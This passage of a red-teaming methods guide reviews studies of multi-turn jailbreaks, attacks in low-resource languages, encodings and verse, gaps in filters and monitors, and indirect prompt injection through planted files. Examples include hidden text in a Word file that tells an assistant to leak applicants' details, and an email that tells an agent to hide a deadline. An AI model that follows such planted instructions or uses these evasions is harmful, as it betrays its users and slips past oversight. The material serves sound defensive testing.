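If the false turns arrive as conversation history, a check on the newest message may cover only a request to continue. A check on the model's replies also misses the false turns, because the model never produced them. A chat product can solve part of this by using its own stored record of the conversation, but a user can still paste a false record into a message. Testers should try both false history and pasted records.

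### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

The largest recent comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in total, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. They tested the models without the system prompts, content filters and other safeguards of a finished product.

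The table gives results for nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
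| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

In multi-turn conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models, about a third of GPT-5.4's. Someone choosing a model by its single-turn score would have rated GPT-5.4 far above Nova 2 Lite.

The Amazon results also contradict the rule, suggested by Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, that conversations are always more dangerous than single prompts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that multi-turn success rates in that study were two to ten times the single-turn rates and reached 92.78% on Mistral Large-2. Conley and Chang don't explain why the Nova models showed the opposite pattern. They describe their work as a comparison, not a test of causes, and they don't report matching the two sets of prompts request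 by request. The Nova models may be weak against tricks that were more common in the single-turn set.

Turning on reasoning mode lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn ASR by 44.83 points and its single-turn ASR by about 10. Perhaps reasoning before replying helps the model work out where a conversation is going, but this result comes from one model, and reasoning may not help others as much. The difference is still a good reason for red teams to test every mode that customers can select, including the fast, cheap ones.

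Attack success depended more on the model than on the strategy. Across five families of multi-turn strategy, the average attack success rate over all 15 models ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. Within each family, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

Cisco's percentages are shares of attacks. Its 1,456 conversations contained about 4.8 attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one success is probably higher. With about 466 attacks per model, the 95% margin of error for GPT-5.4 is roughly four points either way, or more if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Cisco deliberately included difficult prompts that had worked before, so the rates don't indicate how often ordinary misuse succeeds.

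In July, the 88% figure reappeared in news about biological weapons. The headline of The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* also gives attack success rates as high as 88%. The article relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had drawn information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Its range of 8% to 88% for 15 models matches the May study's range for all harms together, which Cybersecurity Dive had reported in May as a general range. The 88% is therefore Grok's success rate, with reasoning off, across all kinds of requests, not just biological ones. Cisco made only about five attacks per model in most harm categories, too few to give a useful rate for biological requests.

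Results can be very different for products with safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four newer models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, but it jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Developers guard against these harms more heavily than most others, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be much cheaper to jailbreak for fraud.

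### Does conversation weaken refusal, or just allow more tries?

The gaps Cisco reported have at least two possible explanations. The conversation history might make the model less likely to refuse, as it did in the swearing experiment. Or a conversation might give the attacker more attempts, each informed by the last reply. The extra attempts would give the attacker more chances to succeed even if the history had no effect on the model.

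If conversation history makes a model less likely to refuse, the provider needs to train its models on long conversations. If the number of tries is the main problem, the provider gains more from limiting retries and acting against accounts that keep trying.

The swearing experiment is good evidence that conversation history has its own effect on compliance. The last message stayed the same, and the researchers measured the probability of compliance at a single point, so extra tries can't explain the rise from 17.3% to 99.9%. The attack also generally worked with the conversation pasted into one message, so the accumulated text seems to matter more than turn-taking.

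There is also plenty of evidence that the number of tries affects the success rate. When Russinovich and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of ten Crescendo runs succeeded, the success rate against GPT-4 rose from 56.2% to 98%. Zhang and colleagues examined this more closely by running five multi-turn attacks under different conditions. In the original set-ups, each attack used its own judge and could make up to 50 exchanges with the model. With a smaller budget, each had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and couldn't restart. Under stricter judging, three judges had to agree. The table gives the share of 159 requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-5.

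| Attack | Original set-up | Smaller budget | Stricter judging | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With both changes, Crescendo moved from last place to second, and Foot-In-The-Door fell from second to last. Much of the apparent strength of some attacks came from longer searches or lenient judges. Crescendo hardly depended on the budget. Its rate even rose slightly, and on GPT-4o it rose by about five points. That rise is probably random variation, which suggests that small differences in the table mean little.

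Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks and found that the method of writing messages mattered most. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, generated each message using the previous reply, while the other three used messages planned in advance. Feedback may therefore matter separately from history and the number of tries. But repeated runs of Crescendo's one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's varied strategies, which again suggests that trying many times helps.

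All five attacks use conversations, so MT-JailBench doesn't show how a single-turn attacker would do with the same budget. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison, with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns covering 2,665 harmful aims. The conversations did better than single prompts for the same aims, by a margin that grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the ASR by up to 44.8 points.

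The scripts don't adapt to the model's replies, so feedback during the conversation can't explain the gap. But Song and colleagues had already tested candidate scripts on several models, keeping those that worked and rewriting or discarding the others. A different system wrote the single prompts, and it may produce weaker attacks. Picking the categories where single prompts did worst also makes the largest gains look bigger, since some of those low scores were probably due to chance.

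Song and colleagues' figures for repeated attempts are easier to interpret. On GPT-4.1 mini, 80.4% of the conversations succeeded on the first attempt and 93.2% within ten, according to a judge based on GPT-4o mini. On a small DeepSeek model, the rate measured by the same judge rose from 26.6% to 77.9%, a larger increase than the biggest gain from adding turns. But that judge was unreliable on DeepSeek's replies. In a sample, a GPT-based judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers only 13.4% of the time. With Llama Guard, the other main judge, the first-attempt rate was 83.3%, but Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies in the sample that people considered harmless.

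Conversation history can weaken refusal without any extra tries, but extra tries and lenient judging account for a good part of many published multi-turn success rates. How much each contributes on current models is still unknown. *M2S* cites a widely cited comparison in which human multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. This comparison is even less help in separating the causes, because it changes the attacker as well as the number of turns, and a skilled person might also have written better single prompts.

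### Testing a conversation

A red team can measure history and tries separately on its own product. It needs the same requests, the same judge and the same number of messages in each of the main tests. With a budget of ten messages per request, the plan might look like this:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The direct request, sent ten times in new chats | How often the model gives in by chance |
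| Ten disguised single prompts in new chats, each rewritten after the last reply | The effect of disguise, tries and feedback, without history |
| One conversation of up to ten messages | What history adds |
| The last message of a successful conversation, sent alone | Whether that success needed the history |
| A successful conversation pasted into one message | Whether real turns matter |

The most useful comparison is between the ten rewritten prompts and the conversation. If they succeed equally often, the product has no special weakness to long conversations, although it may have a serious weakness to repeated attempts. The last two tests follow up on successful attacks, and each needs several tries because a single refusal could be chance.

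Every message should count towards the budget, including those the tester deletes after a refusal. Published budgets vary a lot. *PsychoPass* (2026) allows eight turns and two backtracks, Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed ten of each, and the original Crescendo tests allowed ten runs of ten rounds, or up to 100 messages for one request. The logs should also keep deleted messages, because a transcript with the refusals removed looks like a conversation in which the model never objected. Testers should record their time too, because ten messages in a careful conversation can take much longer to write than ten separate prompts. The formula for repeated attempts can then help them plan how many runs to make.

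The goal should stay fixed even though the wording changes, so before the test starts, the team should write down what the reply must contain. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this for all ten of their requests. A phishing email, for example, had to include a particular link, look legitimate and create urgency. They still found that automated judges didn't always apply the criteria as intended, and they carried out by hand the five attacks they studied closely. For split tasks, the judge should apply the criteria to all the replies together.

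The team should also record when someone could have noticed. A reviewer who doesn't know the goal reads the conversation one turn at a time and marks the first turn at which they would have asked about the user's purpose, and the first at which they would have stopped helping. For the parking permit, the result might be:

| Turn | What the user asks | The message alone | The conversation so far |
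|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How councils make permits hard to copy | Harmless | Harmless |
| 2 | What wardens check | Harmless | Harmless |
| 3 | Why they caught a recent fake | Harmless | Probably harmless; a journalist might ask |
| 4 | How "he" could have avoided that | Unclear | Ask about the purpose |
| 5 | To put it all in order as a set of steps | Harmless | Stop |

Suppose a reviewer would have asked a question at turn 4, one turn before the model gives the forbidden result. A monitor that raises an alarm at turn 7 has detected the misuse, but three turns after the reviewer would have and two turns after the user got the answer. A report that records only whether the monitor raised an alarm would omit that delay.

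Reviewers should read the attacks mixed with harmless conversations that begin the same way. Otherwise they will expect trouble and mark it too early. If they also flag many of the harmless users, such as journalists and permit inspectors, at turn 4, that is too early for a monitor to block anyone, and it may be better for the model to ask why the user wants to know.

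## Unusual languages, encodings and wording

A user can also change only how the request is written. They can use another language, including a low-resource one, mix two languages in one message, or transliterate the text, for example by writing Thai in Roman letters. They can also encode the text with a cipher, Base64 or altered spelling, or keep to ordinary English and change the wording. Someone asking how to forge a parking permit might call it a "replica", ask how people forged permits in the past, use printers' technical terms, or write the question as a poem.

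Many people write to a model in another language because it is the one they speak, not to disguise a request. A Khmer speaker who asks in Khmer for a forged permit is making a direct request, but the model may refuse it less reliably than it would in English. Multilingual tests therefore measure how well a product handles its ordinary users as well as people who switch languages to get around refusals.

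### Why the model can follow what its safeguards miss

All three methods rely mainly on mismatched generalization, which here means that the model can follow requests written in Zulu, Base64 or verse, but its refusal training probably includes few harmful requests in those forms. A monitor can have the same gap, and the gap can be bigger if the monitor is a weaker model than the one it protects.

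A disguised request fails if the model can't understand it, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64, but more capable models lose this protection. The UK AI Security Institute warns that more capable systems may even be easier to attack if the user and the model converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

Suppose testers try ten encodings. The current model can decode four of them and the monitor can decode three of those four, so the monitor misses one. If the provider then installs a model that can decode nine and keeps the old monitor, the monitor misses six, although nobody has weakened a safeguard. This gap isn't inevitable, because the new model may refuse some of those requests itself, and a check like Anthropic's probe should keep up better than a separate small classifier.

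### GPT-4 and low-resource languages in 2023

In the best-known study, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. They labelled each reply by hand, as Wei and colleagues had. The table gives the results for five of the languages and for the English originals.

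| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the first four in the table). English had only one attempt per request, so the 53% for Zulu is a fairer comparison with it. Four independent attempts at the rates in the table would have a combined success rate of 84%, close to the 79% observed. GPT-4 answered 22% of requests in at least one of four mid-resource languages, and 11% in at least one of four high-resource ones. All three groups had four attempts per request, so the differences between them are good evidence that the language mattered.

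GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the Hmong requests, although the first column makes Hmong look safer than Zulu. It often identified the language or translated the request instead of answering. A model that understood Hmong better but had the same safety training might have answered many more.

Base64 encoding had worked on about a third of Wei and colleagues' prompts earlier that year, but it succeeded on only 0.2% of the prompts Yong and colleagues tested. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against it. Translating prompts into Zulu still worked, and anyone could do that with a free translation tool.

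### Joint government tests and Singapore's challenges

More recent tests have found smaller and less regular differences. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. People who knew each language judged whether the replies were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

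On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Other languages usually did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the replies to jailbreak prompts were acceptable on at least one of the models. Japanese and Korean have plenty of training text, so a red team can't assume that only low-resource languages need attention. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below on the other.

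These results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators. The jailbreak prompts also put the system's instructions and the user's text in one message, making it harder for the model to tell which to follow.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has run two regional red-teaming challenges. The first, in late 2024, looked for cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine countries produced 1,335 confirmed failures, 69.4% of them in regional languages and 30.6% in English. Without the number of attempts in each language, these shares don't show how often attempts succeeded, and IMDA acknowledges that the testers' own language skills influenced the split.

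The second challenge, in January 2026, was closer to jailbreaking. More than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, which were built in English and then adapted into languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Thai. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt for four types of attack.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
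|---|---|---|
| Phrasing whose intent the application may not recognize in that language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Unusual spelling, characters or data formats | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Politeness, authority and local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| A technical or procedural task that contains the request | 46.3% | 47.3% |

GovInsider, a public-sector news site, reported in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that the exercise showed the applications were far more secure in English. Only the second row of the table, which combines a regional language with an altered spelling or format, supports this. The last row shows almost no difference, and appeals to custom and authority worked better in English.

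One tester in the challenge needed 58 attempts to get the hidden text from an application in English, but only one in Khmer. However, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, shows that the winning English prompt was an argument about the application's instructions, while the Khmer prompt was a simple question. In another case, the same Khmer question drew out one piece of hidden text but failed with another, although nothing else in the application had changed. A red team needs repeated attempts in both languages before it can attribute a difference like this to the language.

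### Agents in seven languages

Most of the applications in Singapore had to protect a secret. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account, would carry out harmful tasks over a conversation. It used 44 tasks from the public benchmark AgentHarm, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 prompts.

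The automated attacker, STING, starts with a plan that gives the user an innocent identity and divides the task into steps. A second model holds the conversation, and two judge models check whether the agent refused and whether it finished the current step. STING tries up to ten plans per prompt, with up to ten turns each. An attack succeeds if the agent completes every step of any one plan.

The table gives the English results. The task score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out. Half of the prompts named the tools the agent should use.

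| Model | Task score, one prompt | Task score, STING | ASR, tools not named | ASR, tools named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 82.9% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 49.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 25.9% | 31.7% |

STING's score is the best result from up to ten plans, while the single prompt was tried once, so some of the gain comes from the extra tries.

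The researchers then repeated the test on three of the models in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. They compared each language with English using a hazard ratio, which here means the relative chance that the next plan will be the first to succeed. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Of the 18 comparisons, 13 showed no clear difference. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu, and the 95% confidence interval for its Telugu ratio was 0.44 to 0.74. It often called the harmful tools in those two languages but used them too poorly to achieve the goal.

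The agents did about equally well on harmless tasks in all seven languages, so lack of skill doesn't explain the overall result. Faulty judging is also unlikely to explain it. When people checked samples of the judges' decisions across the languages, they found that at least 98% of the refusals and completed steps the judges had identified were real, and that the judges had missed no more than 7% of the real ones.

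This seems to contradict the 2023 findings, but the models here are newer, and none of the six languages is as poorly resourced as Hmong or Guarani. STING also hides the user's intent before any translation, so a change of language may add little. Qwen3-Next wrote the attacker's messages in every language, and if it writes worse Telugu than English, the test may understate the risk from a fluent speaker.

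The language affected the filters more clearly. Talokar and colleagues measured how much each of three defences reduced the harmful task score on Qwen3-Next.

| Defence | English | French | Urdu | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small filter on the user's messages | 3.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter, on messages and replies | 12.5% | 17.2% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
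| A safety reminder in the system prompt | 38.9% | 34.8% | 38.9% | 36.7% |

The reminder relies on the main model, which understands all these languages, and worked about equally well in each. The filters are separate models, and both had almost no effect in Telugu. The UK AI Security Institute warned about this kind of gap, though OpenAI's filter did better in French than in English. A red team that tested only the bare model could correctly report that it was no weaker in Telugu than in English and still miss the weakness in the finished product.

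### Encodings

Filters have even more trouble with encoded text. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard, an open-weight filter from Meta, on harmful requests. The filter caught 81.6% of them in plain English and 32.7% in Zulu, but only 4.8% in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, and 2.6% in Base64.

DecipherGuard decodes requests before filtering them. It checks for Base64, then for Zulu, which it translates into English. If it finds neither, it tries each possible letter shift and looks for one that produces English. With additional training on jailbreak prompts, the filter caught 98.7% of the Base64 requests, 84.9% of those in the Caesar cipher and 76.3% of those in Zulu. Decoding without the training raised the share caught across all ten types of jailbreak in the study from 57.7% to 76.2%.

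The decoder recognizes only these three disguises, and the training used the same types of attack as the test, so the results are weak evidence of how the filter would handle an encoding that Yang and colleagues hadn't anticipated. False alarms were rare, at 1.1%, but all the harmless requests were in plain English. A programmer who pastes in Base64 for ordinary work, or a customer who writes in Zulu, is much more likely to trigger the decoder, and nobody measured how often the filter would block them.

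Even after a request gets past a filter, the model still has to decode it and agree to answer. Franco's tests of fixed disguises suggest that the leading models now rarely do. Altered spelling is still worth testing on smaller models and in regional languages, since both models behind the Singapore applications had only 27 billion parameters.

Before testing an encoding, a tester should check that the model can decode a harmless sentence and answer a harmless question in it. If it can't, a failed attack shows only that the model didn't understand. The tester should also send harmless encoded requests through the monitors to see whether the monitors block everything encoded. Testers should try simple misspellings more often than elaborate ciphers, because curious or hurried users will think of misspellings first. If an attack does get an answer, the tester should also check whether the encoding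 made the answer less useful.

### Changes of wording

Testers can reword a request without software or a second language. In the Singapore challenge, Chinese testers used neutral technical synonyms for words that the application was likely to flag. Singaporean testers found that colloquial Malay drew out hidden text more easily than formal Malay translated from English. A Japanese tester, however, succeeded with a very formal request that resembled an administrative instruction, after the same request in English had failed. The most effective style in one language therefore may not work in another.

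The most publicized study of wording is Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues' *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Each poem presented a harmful request through metaphor or a short scene and ended with an explicit instruction. Across 25 models from nine providers, the poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and over 90% with some providers' models.

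Twenty poems by motivated authors could be unusually effective by chance, so the researchers also had a model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 harmful prompts from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. They gave it five of the original poems as examples of style and told it to preserve the meaning of each request. These automatically converted poems succeeded about 43% of the time, so the effect doesn't depend on a gifted poet.

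It is less certain how much verse raises the success rate. The study reports a rate up to 18 times that of the prose originals in its abstract, but only up to three times in its introduction. Ratios can also mislead because they depend on the starting rate. An eighteenfold rise from 1% to 18% adds far fewer harmful replies than a threefold rise from 25% to 75%.

The scoring also favoured the attack, because a reply counted as unsafe if the model engaged willingly with the harmful request, even if it gave no usable instructions. Three of the 25 tested models judged the replies by majority vote. People checked 600 of the roughly 60,000 replies, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement with the model judges. Each model received each prompt only once.

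The poems added metaphor and imagery as well as verse, and the study compared them with plain prose, so it can't separate the effect of verse from the effect of describing one thing as another. A red team could separate them by writing each request in three ways: plainly, in prose with metaphors, and in verse with the same metaphors. The judge should then check that the answer addresses the real request, because the attack has failed if a poem describes a forger as a baker and the model replies with a cake recipe.

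These weaknesses make the exact rates doubtful, but they probably don't account for all of a 43% success rate over 1,200 requests. A follow-up, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), also connects the result to mismatched generalization, and the fan-fiction experiments suggest the same link.

### Native speakers, machine translation and garbled answers

Machine-translated prompts and prompts written by native speakers represent different attackers. A fraudster in London who wants to try Zulu will use a translation tool, which may produce stiff or slightly wrong text, so a tester imitating him should use one too. A fraudster in Kuala Lumpur will write the way people there do, and the Malay results suggest that a test with translated prompts would underestimate his chance of success.

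Native speakers can also notice when a test no longer makes sense. In the joint exercise, Canadian reviewers found that a Cantonese prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test for copyright violations in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Machine translation into Cantonese also needed heavy correction because it kept drifting into Mandarin. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture instead of translating them literally.

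That requires bringing in native speakers before designing the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticizes the joint exercise because Kenya's reviewers labelled the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis but didn't choose the models or define the measures. A company that hires speakers only to label replies may have the same problem, because nobody will have told it which scams or threats are common in that language.

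Garbled replies need their own label. In the joint exercise, one model answered a Telugu question about a private person with nonsense about a film star and then switched into English. Counting such a reply as harmful inflates the ASR, while counting it as a refusal overstates how well the safeguards work. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise. In their next exercise, on agents, they also recorded whether each reply was comprehensible, whether it stayed in the right language and whether it contained invented material (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

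The simplest approach for a red team is to report answers, refusals and unclear replies separately, as Yong and colleagues did, and to ask harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same language. If the model sensibly answers 95% of the harmless questions in English but 40% in Guarani, its attack success rate in Guarani will probably rise as its Guarani improves.

Judge models also have problems with language. In the joint exercise, the judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu replies and 10.6% of Mandarin replies. The most common cause was replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often marked as acceptable. Errors this large can exceed the difference a test is meant to measure. If a judge marks 10% of Telugu replies as harmful but disagrees with native speakers on 15% of all replies, the true rate could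 be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on how many harmful replies it missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

Translating the replies into English for an English-speaking judge doesn't fully solve this, because the translation may make nonsense read as coherent or lose a threat that depends on tone. A native speaker should read a random sample in every language, including replies the judge labeled safe. If the speaker and the judge often disagree, people need to label the remaining replies too.

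### Choosing languages for one product

Few companies can test every language thoroughly, so most need to choose which languages to test first. One reasonable starting point is to multiply each language's share of users by the share of the test plan not yet run in that language. The result estimates how much of the product's use lacks test coverage.

A hypothetical assistant is sold mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. Coverage of a language here means the share of the planned tests that the red team has completed in that language with the monitors running.

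| Language | Share of users | Coverage | Untested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 20% | 30% | 14.0% |
| Tamil | 8% | 10% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 12% | 50% | 6.0% |
| English | 55% | 90% | 5.5% |
| Thai | 4% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Khmer | 1% | 0% | 1.0% |

The untested use totals 37.7%. If the company can hire native speakers for two languages, it should choose Malay and Tamil. Raising both to 90% coverage would reduce the total to 19.3%, while doing the same for Thai and Khmer would reduce it only to 33.2%.

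Each language also has several written forms. GovInsider reports that a Thai bank tested a chatbot for employees' benefits questions in Thai, Romanised Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. In one Thai test, the chatbot named specific shares, which could be taken as investment advice. The Malay tests for the made-up assistant should include colloquial Malay and Malay mixed with English, and the Tamil tests should include Tamil in Roman letters.

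The serious flaw in ranking languages by number of users is that an adversarial user can pick any language the model understands. Khmer comes last in the table, but someone in Singapore can use it with a translation tool. The company should therefore also run a small test in languages with few or no users. It might machine-translate 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests into Thai, Khmer and Hmong and run them alongside the English originals, for a total of 320 replies.

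Suppose the product answers 2 of the 40 harmful requests in English, 3 in Thai, 14 in Khmer and 1 in Hmong. Khmer should move to the top of the list, ahead of Malay, even though only 1% of users use Khmer. If the model also gave sensible answers to only 5 of the 40 harmless Hmong questions, its low count of harmful answers in Hmong is probably due to poor ability in the language rather than safety. The company should repeat the Hmong test whenever it changes the main model, because the new model may be able to process Hmong before the monitors can.

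## Malicious documents and other supplied files

A forbidden request can also be written in plain English and put in a file that the model reads, such as a PDF, a spreadsheet, an email or a comment in a program's code. Someone who wants a forged permit might upload such a file to his own chat, which is a jailbreak, or send it to the council for an employee's AI assistant to read, which is indirect prompt injection.

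| | A user uploads a file to their own chat | An attacker plants a file for someone else's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who is deceived | Nobody using the assistant; the file has to get past the provider's safeguards | The assistant's user, who trusts its answer |
| Who is harmed | Usually outsiders, such as the council or the targets of a phishing message | The assistant's user, their employer or the people whose data it can reach |
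| Who usually owns the problem | The provider's safety or policy team | The product's security team |

Bug bounties follow the same division, as do OpenAI's rules. Researchers report flaws in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to the company's security response centre, which treats them much like other software flaws.

Some files don't clearly belong to either team. A fraudster might upload a stranger's template without knowing everything in it, or a user's own file might make a coding agent attack someone else's website. Each team could assume that the other tests such files, so the red-team plan should name one owner for all supplied files.

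### What a user can do with an uploaded file

An uploaded file can contain the request itself, like the half-finished worksheet on forging a permit. It can also be a fake policy or authorisation. For example, a user could upload a letter on council notepaper that names them as a fraud tester and allows the assistant to describe forgeries. The model can't verify the letter any better than a typed claim to the same identity, but an official layout may still make the attack more likely to work. In the competition described below, one participant wrote formal documents presented as replacements for the agent's normal rules, and 11 similar versions worked in 8 scenarios and on 5 models. Those documents were planted in other people's tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about files that users upload themselves.

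Users can hide text in their own uploads to get it past moderation. The page may look innocent to a moderator who opens the file, and a check that examines a picture of the page may also miss the hidden text, but the model can still receive it.

Researchers have published much more about planted files than about these uploads, so a red team will probably have to measure uploads on its own product.

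### Why a file can act as an instruction

A file's text is part of the same input as the system prompt and the user's message, so the model has to use markers, position and wording to infer which parts have authority. An attacker can imitate all three to some extent.

The model can't ignore every instruction in a file, because users often want it to follow them. For example, a manager might upload a style guide and ask for a rewrite, or a programmer might ask a coding agent to install a project using the included notes. Whether the model should follow an instruction in a file depends on what the user asked for.

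Attackers can therefore write instructions that fit the task. In one scenario from the competition, the user asked an agent to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contained a planted instruction for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking emails as read is a normal part of that job, so the action itself wouldn't look suspicious.

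### Following a file from upload to tool call

Suppose an applicant emails the council a Word file with a hidden line telling any AI assistant to recommend approval and send the other applicants' details to an outside address. The attack can get through at four points.

**Upload.** The council's mail system scans the file for malicious software and finds none, because the attack consists of ordinary sentences. The council may have no check for instructions addressed to an assistant. The file may also reach the assistant without being uploaded, since many assistants search a company's mail and storage for relevant material. In a 2026 attack on Copilot for Word, the assistant could find a poisoned file while searching the victim's OneDrive, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

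**Text extraction.** Software turns the file into plain text for the model. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that Word removes colour and font size at this point, so small white text that the employee can't see becomes the same as any other text for the model. The missing check is to compare the extracted text with what a person can see. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, describes a check that makes an image of each page, runs text recognition on it and compares the result with the extracted text. This would catch the white line, but not a visible instruction on page 40 that nobody reads.

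When a council employee asks for a summary of a file, the text extracted from the file enters the model's context along with the request. A monitor that checks only typed messages would miss that text. The product may also fail to record that the file came from outside the council. If so, later checks can't treat the file more cautiously than a colleague's memo.

**Tool call.** If the assistant can only write text, the hidden line can at worst produce a misleading summary. If it can send email or open web addresses, the line can also leak data. A check before each tool call should test whether the action follows from the employee's request. A request for a summary, for instance, doesn't require sending email. The check should also cover actions that don't look like sending a message, such as loading a picture from a web address, which sends any data in the address to the server.

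### 271,588 attempts to plant instructions

The best large-scale evidence on planted text comes from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan with several AI companies and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The researchers designed 41 scenarios, but their main results exclude the four from a pilot round.

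In each scenario, an agent carried out an ordinary task for a user, and the participant controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as a product review or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The rates below are all per attempt.

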